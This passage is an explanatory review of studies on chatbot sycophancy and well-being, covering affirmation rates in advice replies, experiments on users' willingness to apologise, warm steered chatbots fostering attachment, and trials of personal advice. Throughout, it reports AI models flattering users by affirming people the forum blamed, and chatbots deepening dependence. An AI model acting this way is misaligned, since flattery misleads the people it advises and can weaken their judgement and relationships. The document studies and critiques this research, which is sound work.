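| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 48 points above people, so about 87% | 39% |
| AmItheAsshole posts in which the forum blamed the writer | 2,000 | 51% | 0%, because of how the posts were chosen |
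| Statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a signature | 6,560 | 47% | No human rate reported |

Press reports usually lead with the paper's summary figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47, which makes it a gap in percentage points, although nothing was subtracted to get the 47. A reader who took it as a ratio would expect models to affirm about 58% of the advice-seekers, but the actual rate was far higher.

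The rates also leave out most of the replies. For the median model, only 885 replies to the advice questions (29% of prompts) and 1,432 to the harmful statements (22%) took an explicit position. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they left out neutral and implicitly affirming replies because human annotators couldn't reliably tell the two apart. Counting these replies in other ways still showed models affirming much more than people did.

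According to the preprint, the models judging the forum posts had to answer only whether the writer was in the wrong. Random guessing would have cleared about 50% of the writers the forum blamed, so an average of 51% shows that models disagree with the forum but doesn't by itself show that they favour the user. The two-sided test in ELEPHANT is better evidence of that.

The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an illustrative case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment on the forum explained that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the rates apply to models that companies have since replaced.

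### Three experiments on being told you were right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts adapted from forum posts. Forum users had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had said the writer was not at fault. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum users, wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, and answered questions as if they were the writer.

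According to the preprint, the researchers used GPT-4o's own reply as the affirming version. To keep the other reply similar, they had GPT-4o rewrite the first in the same style but with the forum's verdict and arguments.

In the third experiment, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable.

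The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were after affirming replies than after disapproving ones, with 95% intervals in brackets. The two trust scales run from 0 to 7, and the others from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined conflicts, warm or neutral style (804 people) | Imagined conflicts, "human" or "AI" adviser (801 people) | Own conflicts, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
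| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

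The effects were all in the same direction, but those on judgement were between a third and two thirds smaller when people discussed their own conflicts instead of imagined ones. This is unsurprising, since people know much more about their own lives than they can learn from a chatbot's reply. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use the larger figures from imagined conflicts to predict effects on real users.

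Cheng and colleagues also report the live-chat results as a 25% increase in feeling right and a 10% decrease in willingness to repair. These percentages depend on the arbitrary number at which the scale starts. If the same seven answers were numbered 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 25% would become about 33%. From the published figures, average willingness to repair in the live chat must have been about 4.9 after disapproval and 4.4 after affirmation, so participants whom the chatbot affirmed were still, on average, above the midpoint of 4.

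In the preprint, "willingness to repair" is the average agreement with three statements: I should apologise, I should do something to make it better, and I should change certain aspects of myself so that this wouldn't happen again. These measure beliefs about what one owes, and only loosely measure intentions. Someone who has become more convinced of being right will naturally agree with them less, so the first two rows of the table aren't entirely separate findings.

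The measure closest to actual behaviour is the message participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that 75% of these messages apologised or admitted fault after disapproving replies, compared with 50% after affirming ones. They describe such a message only for the imagined conflicts, so the apologies seem to have been addressed to imaginary people.

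A warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair things, so the effect came from the verdict rather than the tone. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply with an AI label, so evaluators can't use trust to measure influence.

Affirmation also had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. But the study did not assign people to see it that way, and someone who already agrees with a verdict may well call it objective for that reason.

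### Affirmed compared with what?

None of the three experiments included a neutral reply or a group that talked to no chatbot. In the live chat, participants' average rating of being in the right was about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after disapproval. Without a baseline, this difference could come entirely from the affirming chatbot raising ratings, entirely from the disapproving one lowering them, or from some of each.

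Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks a neutral condition and explain that readers often took neutral replies as implicit agreement. A group that wrote about the conflict for ten minutes instead of talking to a chatbot would have avoided this difficulty. Without such a group, "sycophantic AI reduces willingness to repair" means only that people were less willing to repair the conflict than after talking to a chatbot that told them they had behaved badly. The practical importance of the result depends on which of the two chatbots is closer to the user's real alternative, such as a friend, a forum or a night's sleep.

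### When an apology is due

Less willingness to apologise is a harm only if an apology was due. For the imagined conflicts, the claim that one was due rests on the forum's view, which the researchers took from the verdict of the top comment, according to the preprint. They also picked conflicts in which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, and these are probably more debatable than the average post with a verdict against the writer.

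In a July 2026 letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng questioned the human baseline, doubting that highly rated comments reflect real social life and adding that humans "are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026), Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and each role calls for a different degree of agreement. They defend strangers with no stake in the conflict as one sensible standard, and note that the findings held when they used the judgements of paid online workers instead. The second group strengthens the comparison, but both groups heard only the writer's side.

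The live chat lacked even that reference. The participants brought their own conflicts, over things like excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and nobody judged who had been at fault. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately looked for ambiguous situations because people's views about those are easier to change. This was reasonable for detecting an effect, but it makes the effect harder to call good or bad. Some of the 800 people had presumably done nothing wrong, and half of those talked to a chatbot that called their behaviour unjustified.

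Whether a drop in apologies is harmful depends on how often an apology was due. If affirmation prevents 25 apologies per 100 people, and apologies were due in 80% of those cases, then 20 people failed to make an apology they owed and 5 avoided one they didn't owe. If apologies were due in only 40% of those cases, then 10 people failed to make an apology they owed and 15 avoided one they didn't, so the same measured effect looks more like a benefit. The third repair statement is the most delicate, because a woman whose partner mistreats her would be better off if she stopped believing that she should change herself so that it won't happen again.

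A better outcome would be how well people's apologies follow the facts of the case:

$$D = P(\text{apologise}\mid \text{due}) - P(\text{apologise}\mid \text{not due})$$

A chatbot that condemns everyone might lead 75% of users to apologise both when they were at fault and when they weren't. One that affirms everyone might lead 50% to apologise in each case. Both chatbots score $D = 0$. A chatbot whose users apologised 75% of the time when they were at fault and 30% of the time when they weren't would score 0.45, even though it would produce fewer apologies overall than the condemning chatbot if some users weren't at fault. To measure $D$, an evaluator needs conflicts of both kinds, including some in which several groups of people agree that the writer did nothing wrong. The *Science* experiments used imagined conflicts of only one kind.

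The result still matters because it is good evidence that one conversation can shift people's view of their own conduct in whichever direction the chatbot leans. Whether this is harmful depends on how often chatbots lean the wrong way, and the audit and the two-sided tests suggest that the 2025 models often did.

### Becoming more certain

An experiment with a proper control group supports part of this. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots, most of them about political issues. The first, described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), had 1,083 participants. Three groups discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot had no special instructions, another's validated their views and the third's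 questioned them. A fourth group chatted about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their opinion and certainty before and after.

Validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain than they were before the conversation, while disagreeing chatbots made them less so. This makes it more likely that the affirming chatbot in the *Science* experiments contributed to the effect found there, though it doesn't prove this for personal conflicts.

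The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which flattering replies usually combine. Some chatbots gave facts on one side of the issue, and others only validated or disagreed. Attitudes changed mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came from the validation. If the same holds for personal advice, "that must have been awful" would make the woman with the debt like the chatbot, and a list of reasons why people who hide debts do it again would change her mind. An evaluator who counts only warm phrases would miss the part of the reply that is more likely to change her mind.

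Rathje and colleagues also recorded which chatbots people chose to talk to, a measure closer to behavior than a rating is. People consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over ones that challenged them, and they regarded the sycophantic ones as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

"Overconfidence" is a strong word for greater certainty about gun control, since there is no answer key for how certain a person should be. The word better fits another result, that people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy after talking to sycophantic chatbots. An evaluator can check this kind of overconfidence with arithmetic instead of an answer key. If everyone in a group estimates their own percentile within that group, the true percentiles must average about 50. A group whose estimates average 62 is overestimating itself by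 12 points, even though nobody can tell which members are wrong.

A task with a right answer allows a more direct test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule with feedback from a chatbot. The chatbot confirmed some people's guesses and gave others evidence against theirs. The researchers recorded who found the rule and how each person's confidence changed, so they could check whether confirming feedback had still increased confidence among people who failed to find the rule. That would be miscalibration in the strict sense, but in the user rather than the chatbot.

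### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

All these conversations lasted minutes. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* quotes Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, who has found that sycophancy tends to worsen the longer someone interacts with a model. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, a working paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, includes a three-week study and concludes that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships.

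The largest of the longer experiments is about warmth and companionship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, ran two trials with 3,534 British adults. They wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with the user, as a drug trial varies a dose. The chatbot sought this relationship through humour, claims of having feelings, talk about itself and signs of personal interest.

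To do this they used a steering vector. When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained one extra list of numbers, $v$, on pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding replies, so that adding it at one middle layer would make the first kind of reply more likely:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

Here $h$ is the layer's normal output and $\lambda$ is the dose. The model, Llama-3.1-70B, was warmest at $\lambda = +1$, behaved normally at 0, and was cold and formal at −1. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In a separate study, 297 people perceived the chatbot as more relationship-seeking as the dose increased, with little loss of coherence. By an automated rating, the typical model released in 2025 corresponds to a dose of about 0.28.

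Instructing the model to be warm would have been simpler, but users can undo that instruction. When simulated users asked a chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, instructed models shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25.

But steering changed more than warmth. On a standard test, the model's sycophancy rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Steering toward warmth in the trials therefore probably also made the model agree more, so an evaluator can't attribute the whole effect to warmth.

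In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned a dose, a topic (emotional matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The second trial had 1,506 people, assigned in the same way, but they had one session and then a follow-up about a month later.

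### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. After every conversation, Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress, a weekly rating of the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

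On average over the month, people found the warm chatbots (positive doses) 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones (negative doses), with a 95% interval from 5.4 to 9.5, and 5.4 points more likeable. They did not find the warm chatbots more helpful. The difference was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.9 to 2.3.

Warm chatbots were rated 11 points more engaging than cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more by the twentieth, partly because people tired of the warm ones and partly because they grew to like the cold ones. A company that tested both versions for a day would therefore have overestimated how much its users would prefer the warm one a month later. Ratings peaked at moderate warmth and fell at the highest levels.

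The results for wanting were different. Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with the warm chatbots. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and more steeply at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may reflect the approaching end more than a gradual build-up. At the end of the month, people who had used the warm chatbots also rated themselves 5.8 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

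The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot on a fixed schedule, so they couldn't use the number of conversations to tell who wanted more. Instead, after the last task, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either finish at once or stay to say goodbye. Staying took extra time for the same pay. Overall, 44% stayed. Their separation distress ratings averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left, which suggests that the ratings and the decision to stay partly reflect the same thing.

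The dose had no significant average effect on whether people said goodbye ($p = 0.389$), although it did on the ratings. Goodbyes were most common at moderately warm doses but also common at the coldest one, so averaging the warm and cold groups hid the pattern. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal machine would respond to a goodbye. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% at the other doses. One person may have stayed to say goodbye out of affection and another out of curiosity, and the count of goodbyes doesn't distinguish between these motives.

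### One more case in every twenty or so

Averages can hide a minority who develop a problem, so Kirk and colleagues also drew a line through each person's ratings over the month. They sorted people by whether liking and wanting were rising or falling:

| | Wanting rises | Wanting falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rises** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking falls** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

They treat the group with falling liking and rising wanting as showing signs of dependency. The warm chatbots produced one additional person with this profile for every 20 to 23 people, depending on the version of the paper, compared with the cold ones. That is a difference in risk of 4 to 5 percentage points, since the figure is

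$$\text{number needed to harm} = \frac{1}{\text{risk with warm} - \text{risk with cold}}$$

The name of this measure comes from medicine, where the harm is usually an event such as a heart attack. Here "harm" is defined by the direction of two lines, so someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their enjoyment fell from 70 to 68 fits the profile, though few clinicians would worry about them. The wanting line is based on at most four weekly ratings, and the statistical model pulls uncertain individual lines towards the average, which for wanting was rising. Some people are therefore probably in the dependency group because of other people's ratings.

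The difference between the warm and cold groups is still informative because both went through the same sorting. That difference doesn't mean one new addict per twenty users, and the 23.4% isn't a rate of dependence.

### No measurable change in health

Kirk and colleagues found no clear difference in health between the warm and cold chatbot groups after four weeks. People's stronger attachment to the warm chatbots might have been a good sign if those chatbots had made them healthier. They combined standard questionnaires into a score for emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) and another for social health (loneliness and social contact). The groups differed by −0.02 standard deviations in emotional health (interval −0.10 to 0.06) and by 0.05 in social health (interval −0.04 to 0.13).

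These null results are informative because they make average differences much larger than 0.1 standard deviations unlikely. With a difference of 0.1, a random member of the better group would score better than a random member of the other about 53% of the time. The trial can't rule out a serious effect on a few people, and because it compares warm chatbots with cold ones, it doesn't show how either compares with having no chatbot.

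The topic had a small effect. People who talked about emotional matters for a month scored 0.09 standard deviations lower in emotional health than those who debated policy (interval 0.02 to 0.17 lower). To see whether the emotional conversations had done harm, Kirk and colleagues compared each group with people who had had a single conversation. The policy group scored 0.16 standard deviations higher than its single-conversation counterpart. For the emotional group, they report a difference of −0.01 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The minus sign may be a misprint, since the middle of that interval is about +0.015, but there was no clear change either way. They suggest that people missed an opportunity to do something better but weren't directly harmed.

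That reading depends on comparing two trials that recruited separately. The same pool of people could have joined either, but those who agree to a month of daily conversations may differ from those who agree to one session. Chance decided some of the comparisons in the paper but not others:

| Comparison | Did chance decide? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warm or cold chatbot | Yes | Separation distress, +6.0 points |
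| Emotional or political topics | Yes | Emotional health, −0.09 standard deviations |
| Memory or no memory | Yes | No effect on how engaging people found it |
| A month or a single conversation | No | Goodbyes, 44% and 28% |
| People who said goodbye or left | No | Separation distress, 65.6 and 35.9 |

People in the month-long trial had twice the odds of saying goodbye. This could be because attachment grows with use, or because people who tire of a chatbot drop out before the end. Even after one short session, 28% stayed to say goodbye, perhaps from habit, since many people say "please" and "thank you" to machines.

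### What a return visit means

Companies can count return visits more easily than almost anything else, but a high count can be a sign of benefit or of dependence. The title of the *Science* paper includes "promotes dependence", based on evidence that people trusted the affirming chatbot more and rated themselves more likely to ask it similar questions again. But people also return to a dentist who treats them well, so wanting to return may not show dependence.

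The number of visits alone doesn't show whether a chatbot is helping someone. Two women might each open the chatbot on twenty evenings after finding out about a debt. One asks about the loan agreement, then about a budget, then about how to start a difficult conversation. The other asks every night whether she was right to be angry, and feels calm until the next evening. Both have twenty visits in the usage log. A low count is also ambiguous, since a woman who never comes back may have solved her problem or given up on getting help.

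Evaluators can start to separate such cases by distinguishing liking from wanting. If someone returns as often as before but finds the visits less helpful and less pleasant, benefit is a less convincing explanation for their return. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots raised attachment without raising helpfulness or health, which fits that worrying pattern. But sadness at an ending isn't a symptom in itself, since people are often sad to finish a course of therapy that helped them.

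Knowing what the visits replace would also help. An evaluator could ask users in advance how often they want to use the chatbot over the next month, then compare their answers with their actual use. Regularly using it more than they wanted to suggests dependence more strongly than frequent use does.

The most direct test is to take the chatbot away. Researchers could randomly choose who loses access for four weeks among daily users who agree to take part and aren't in crisis. If those people phone their friends more and feel no worse, the chatbot was probably replacing something as good. If they feel worse throughout, it was probably helping. If they feel worse for a few days and then better than the people who kept access, the visits were mostly relieving a need that earlier visits had created.

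## Measuring well-being after the conversation

An evaluator who takes a chatbot away from people to see whether they feel worse without it must first decide what "worse" means. A person can be cheerful and lonely at once, or miserable for months after a decision she is glad she made. The evaluator must choose which aspect of well-being to measure, which scale to use, what to compare the results with, how long to wait before measuring, and whether to report averages or count the people who got worse.

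### What to ask

Most studies of chatbots measure mood, life satisfaction, symptoms or loneliness. Mood is how someone feels right now, and life satisfaction is how they judge their life as a whole. Symptoms are signs of a disorder such as depression or anxiety. Loneliness is the feeling of having less company or closeness than one wants.

One reply can move mood, loneliness and life satisfaction in different directions. If the woman with the hidden debt reads something soothing, her mood may rise for the evening while her loneliness stays the same. If she leaves her partner, she may be sad and lonely for months but more satisfied with her life a year later. Researchers should therefore measure the aspect of well-being that their claim is about. Mood fits the claim that a chatbot comforts people, while the claim that it helps them make decisions they can live with is closer to life satisfaction.

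A single question is often enough for mood or life satisfaction. For the other aspects, researchers mostly use established questionnaires, some of them very short:

| Scale | What it asks | Range | Change usually counted as meaningful for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO-5, the World Health Organization's well-being index | How much of the past two weeks the person felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested and found daily life interesting | 0 to 100, higher is better | About 10 points |
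| PHQ-2, from the Patient Health Questionnaire | How often in the past two weeks they had little interest or pleasure in things, or felt down or hopeless | 0 to 6, higher is worse | 2 points, or moving from below 3 to 3 or more |
| GAD-2, from the Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale | How often in the past two weeks they felt nervous or on edge, or couldn't stop worrying | 0 to 6, higher is worse | The same as for the PHQ-2 |
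| Short UCLA Loneliness Scale | How often they lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated | 3 to 9, higher is lonelier | No agreed figure |

The PHQ-2 and GAD-2 are the first two questions of the nine-question PHQ-9 and the seven-question GAD-7. A score of 3 is a reason for a fuller assessment, not a diagnosis. If someone's answer to one question changes from "not at all" to "more than half the days", their score rises by 2 points, so a single bad fortnight can count as a meaningful change.

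These thresholds apply to individuals, so evaluators who apply them to group averages may dismiss a difference that matters. A 3-point difference between two groups' average WHO-5 scores could mean that 30% of one group gained 10 points while everyone else gained nothing.

### Compared with what, and after how long

Suppose that, on a 100-point mood scale, people gain 2 points when they discuss a problem with a chatbot and 5 points when they chat about a hobby. They lose 8 points when they write briefly about a bad memory, and their mood doesn't change when they do nothing. Discussing the problem then has an effect of −3 points compared with chatting about a hobby, +10 compared with writing about a bad memory, and +2 compared with doing nothing.

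Different comparison groups answer different questions. Comparing chatbot users with a group that does nothing shows whether people are better off using the chatbot, but some of the benefit may come from having a daily routine or expecting to improve. Giving the comparison group an activity of similar length accounts for part of that effect. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a 21-day trial, had its comparison group play daily word games. If both groups talk to a chatbot, the evaluator learns only how the style or topic of the conversation affects well-being.

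How long an evaluator waits before measuring well-being should depend on the scale. People can rate their current mood within minutes of the conversation, but the WHO-5, PHQ-2 and GAD-2 ask about the past two weeks, so answers given right away would mostly describe the time before it. The evaluator has to wait at least two weeks for those answers to cover only the time after the conversation. The effects of advice about leaving a partner may take much longer to measure. Levitt's estimate of how break-ups affect happiness was unclear at two months and large at six.

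### Personal advice or a chat about hobbies

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, puts most of these choices into practice. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 UK adults. Each participant picked health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions about that part of their life. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to nine groups of about 256, and each person talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

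People in eight of the nine groups discussed a personal problem. These eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions asked for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model could see the person's demographic details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest.

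Participants filled in ten questionnaires before the conversation, straight after it and two to three weeks later. These included the WHO-5, PHQ-2 and GAD-2, as well as questionnaires on sleep, physical symptoms, social life, work and mood. About 95% came back for the follow-up, and the rate was similar in every group, so selective dropout is unlikely to explain the results.

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. The hobby group also had advice to follow, because GPT-4o made suggestions in roughly two of every five exchanges about hobbies. Nobody checked what people had done, and "followed" could mean anything from sending a message to changing jobs.

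Luettgau and colleagues combined each person's answers into one well-being score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Straight after the conversation, the change in the advice groups' scores was 0.09 lower than the change in the hobby group's (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). Two to three weeks later, the difference was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Any lasting advantage of personal advice over hobby talk was therefore probably no larger than 0.04 standard deviations on average.

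The abstract describes the early difference as advice having "temporarily reduced well-being". As in the *Science* experiments, though, a difference between two groups doesn't show which of them changed. According to the discussion section, the hobby conversations gave people a temporary lift, so well-being in the advice groups may not have fallen. People in the hobby group had also just answered 16 questions about their health, work or relationships, so a hobby may have been a welcome change of subject.

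Every participant talked to GPT-4o, which also limits the claim in the paper's full title that advice "does not improve their well-being". Scores returned to roughly their starting level in all the groups, but the trial can't show what they would have been without either kind of conversation.

Combining ten questionnaires makes the score stable but can dilute an effect on one aspect of well-being. The combined score accounts for only 27.3% of the variation in people's answers. If advice raised mood by 0.2 standard deviations, and mood questions carried a fifth of the weight, the combined score would rise by 0.04. An evaluator who cares mainly about loneliness should report it separately.

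### Counting the people who got worse

The averages could hide people the advice had harmed, so Luettgau and colleagues also looked at individual changes in PHQ-2 and GAD-2 scores. They counted people whose score rose from below 3 to 3 or above, and people whose score rose by at least 2 points. The first count includes a small change from 2 to 3 but misses a clear worsening from 4 to 6, which the second count includes.

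About 6–8% of people in each condition got worse by these criteria, with similar rates for advice and hobbies. Without the hobby group, an evaluator might have reported that personal advice from a chatbot harms around 7% of users. The comparison suggests that most of these people would have got worse anyway, since moods vary and a two-question scale is noisy.

About 240 people in the hobby group completed the follow-up, so the margin of error on the difference is around 3.5 percentage points. If advice had raised the rate from 7% to 10%, the trial could easily have missed it.

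### Why the followers' gains don't show that the advice worked

Within the advice groups, people who said they had followed the advice improved by 0.11 standard deviations more at the follow-up than those who hadn't. The advice may not have caused this difference, because people chose whether to follow it. Those who did may have been more ready to change, less tired or less overwhelmed to begin with.

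The timing supports this doubt, because people who later followed the advice had already improved by 0.05 more than the others straight after the conversation, before anyone could act on it. In the hobby group, followers had gained 0.13 more than non-followers straight after the conversation and 0.17 more at the follow-up. If the advice caused these gains, advice about a serious problem would have to help about as much as advice about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues say that the finding is correlational and that people who like to please researchers may report both following advice and feeling better.

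Levitt's way of dividing one difference by another offers a further check. Giving the model personal information raised the share of followers from 73.6% to 77.7%, and raised well-being at the follow-up by 0.05 standard deviations. The researchers assigned this setting at random, so readiness to change can't explain the difference. If personal information helped only by persuading more people to follow the advice, each extra follower must have gained

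$$\frac{0.05}{0.777-0.736}\approx 1.2 \text{ standard deviations}$$

That is eleven times the 0.11 above, which is hard to believe after a single conversation. Personal information probably also helped in other ways, perhaps by making people feel understood, or else the two small differences are partly noise. Even so, the personalised conversations did no better than hobby talk at the follow-up.

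### Harmful replies that nobody saw

A second model screened every reply in the trial before the participant saw it. If it flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o generated another. After checking the flagged replies by hand, Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful and that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one.

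The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with a filter that ordinary users did not have. The filter made little difference to the averages. Even if each of those 22 people had lost a full standard deviation of well-being, the average would have dropped by only 0.01 standard deviations. The filter matters more for individual harm, because it removed the replies most likely to hurt someone.

The 0.09% also leaves out any harmful reply that the filter missed. The filter was 96% accurate in tests, but the test cases were fairly clear. The professionals whose ratings trained it had shown only slight to fair agreement, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35, and the researchers dropped the least consistent raters and the most disputed examples. The researchers warn against concluding that AI advice is generally safe.

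Researchers can also remove a risk before a trial starts. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) piloted a five-day trial of relationship advice and found that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation. They changed its instructions before recruiting the 992 people in the main trial. That was the right way to treat the participants, but the results therefore describe a chatbot without that fault. An evaluator should report such changes alongside the outcome.

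### Following advice when the stakes are high

People in this trial followed advice more than 60% of the time even when the stakes were high, and Luettgau and colleagues suggest that this reflects "a potential miscalibration" in how people judge the limits of an AI's competence. Their concern is reasonable, because bad advice about a divorce does more damage than bad advice about a board game, but a steady rate of following advice doesn't show that people made a mistake.

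Suppose the woman with the debt thinks there is a probability $q$ that the chatbot's advice is good. Following good advice gains her $sG$ and following bad advice costs her $sL$, where $s$ is the size of the stakes. She should follow the advice if

$$q\,sG > (1-q)\,sL, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad q > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the possible gain and loss grow in proportion, she needs no more confidence to follow advice about a large loan than about a small one. She should be more cautious if the possible loss grows faster than the possible gain, for example because a decision is hard to reverse, or if the chatbot's advice is worse on serious matters. She needs $q$ above 50% when $L = G$ and above 75% when $L = 3G$.

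Whether people follow too much advice depends on how good the advice is. Suppose they follow 65 out of 100 high-stakes recommendations. If 90 of the 100 were good, people ignored at least 25 good ones. If only 40 were good, they followed at least 25 bad ones. The trial didn't measure how many recommendations were good.

The study's limited evidence on advice quality doesn't support the idea that people should have been warier. The rate of potentially harmful advice had almost no correlation with the stakes (0.03), and the filter had removed the harmful replies it caught. But harmless advice can still be useless or wrong for the person, so this evidence doesn't show that people were well calibrated either.

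The measure of stakes was also rough. GPT-4o graded the main recommendation in each conversation on how consequential it was, how hard it would be to undo and how long it would take, and the researchers combined the three grades. A long fitness programme would therefore score higher than a short one because it takes more hours. Some high-stakes advice is cautious, such as seeing a doctor about chest pain, and following it less often would not be an improvement.

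People followed advice most often for problems of intermediate severity and least often, at 62%, for those they themselves had called very severe. The estimated slope for stakes was −0.08, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.01, so people may have been slightly more careful when more depended on the advice. To find out whether they are careful enough, an evaluator would need to have professionals judge the recommendations at each level of stakes, then compare how often people follow the good ones and the bad ones.

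### Trials that seem to disagree

Other trials have reported everything from clear benefits to none. The trial with the most favourable result measured mood within minutes. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared 334 people who talked to a chatbot with 193 who wrote journal entries on the same topics, such as gratitude, regret and depression. Afterwards everyone answered "How happy are you right now?" from 0 to 100. People were happier after talking to the chatbot than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics, and the chatbot's advantage was about 7 points larger on negative topics than on positive ones.

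"Journalling" here meant writing for about a minute, and the average entry was 12 words long. Someone might describe the lowest point of her life in one sentence and then immediately rate her happiness. The chatbot users had about five minutes on each topic, so part of their advantage may come from the extra time to recover. Heffner and colleagues found that people's first messages to the chatbot closely resembled the journal entries. This suggests that the two groups started out alike, but they still had different amounts of time.

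The tone of the conversations is another likely reason. The chatbot was more positive than the user in 90% of cases, and on negative topics people's messages became more positive as the conversations went on. A chatbot that told the bride in CompanionBench that she and her partner would be so happy might well improve her mood in the same way, but that wouldn't show that the reassurance was justified. Three of the seven researchers worked at Google DeepMind, which develops chatbots.

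The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a much longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). It followed 981 people for four weeks and varied whether they used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether their conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

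The researchers couldn't detect a difference in loneliness between these ways of using a chatbot. Every group in the trial used one, so the result doesn't show that chatbots leave loneliness unchanged. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. To separate these explanations, an evaluator would have to randomly assign how much people use the chatbot.

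*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined, in the same trial, whether people would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Over the month, daily conversations moved their preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only among people whose conversations were personal. An evaluator who measured only loneliness would have missed this shift, which may affect loneliness later.

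In two experiments from the same paper, people said whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then assigned them a partner at random. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had preferred the AI. Trials that assign a chatbot to everyone average over willing and unwilling users, so their results may not hold for people who choose to use one.

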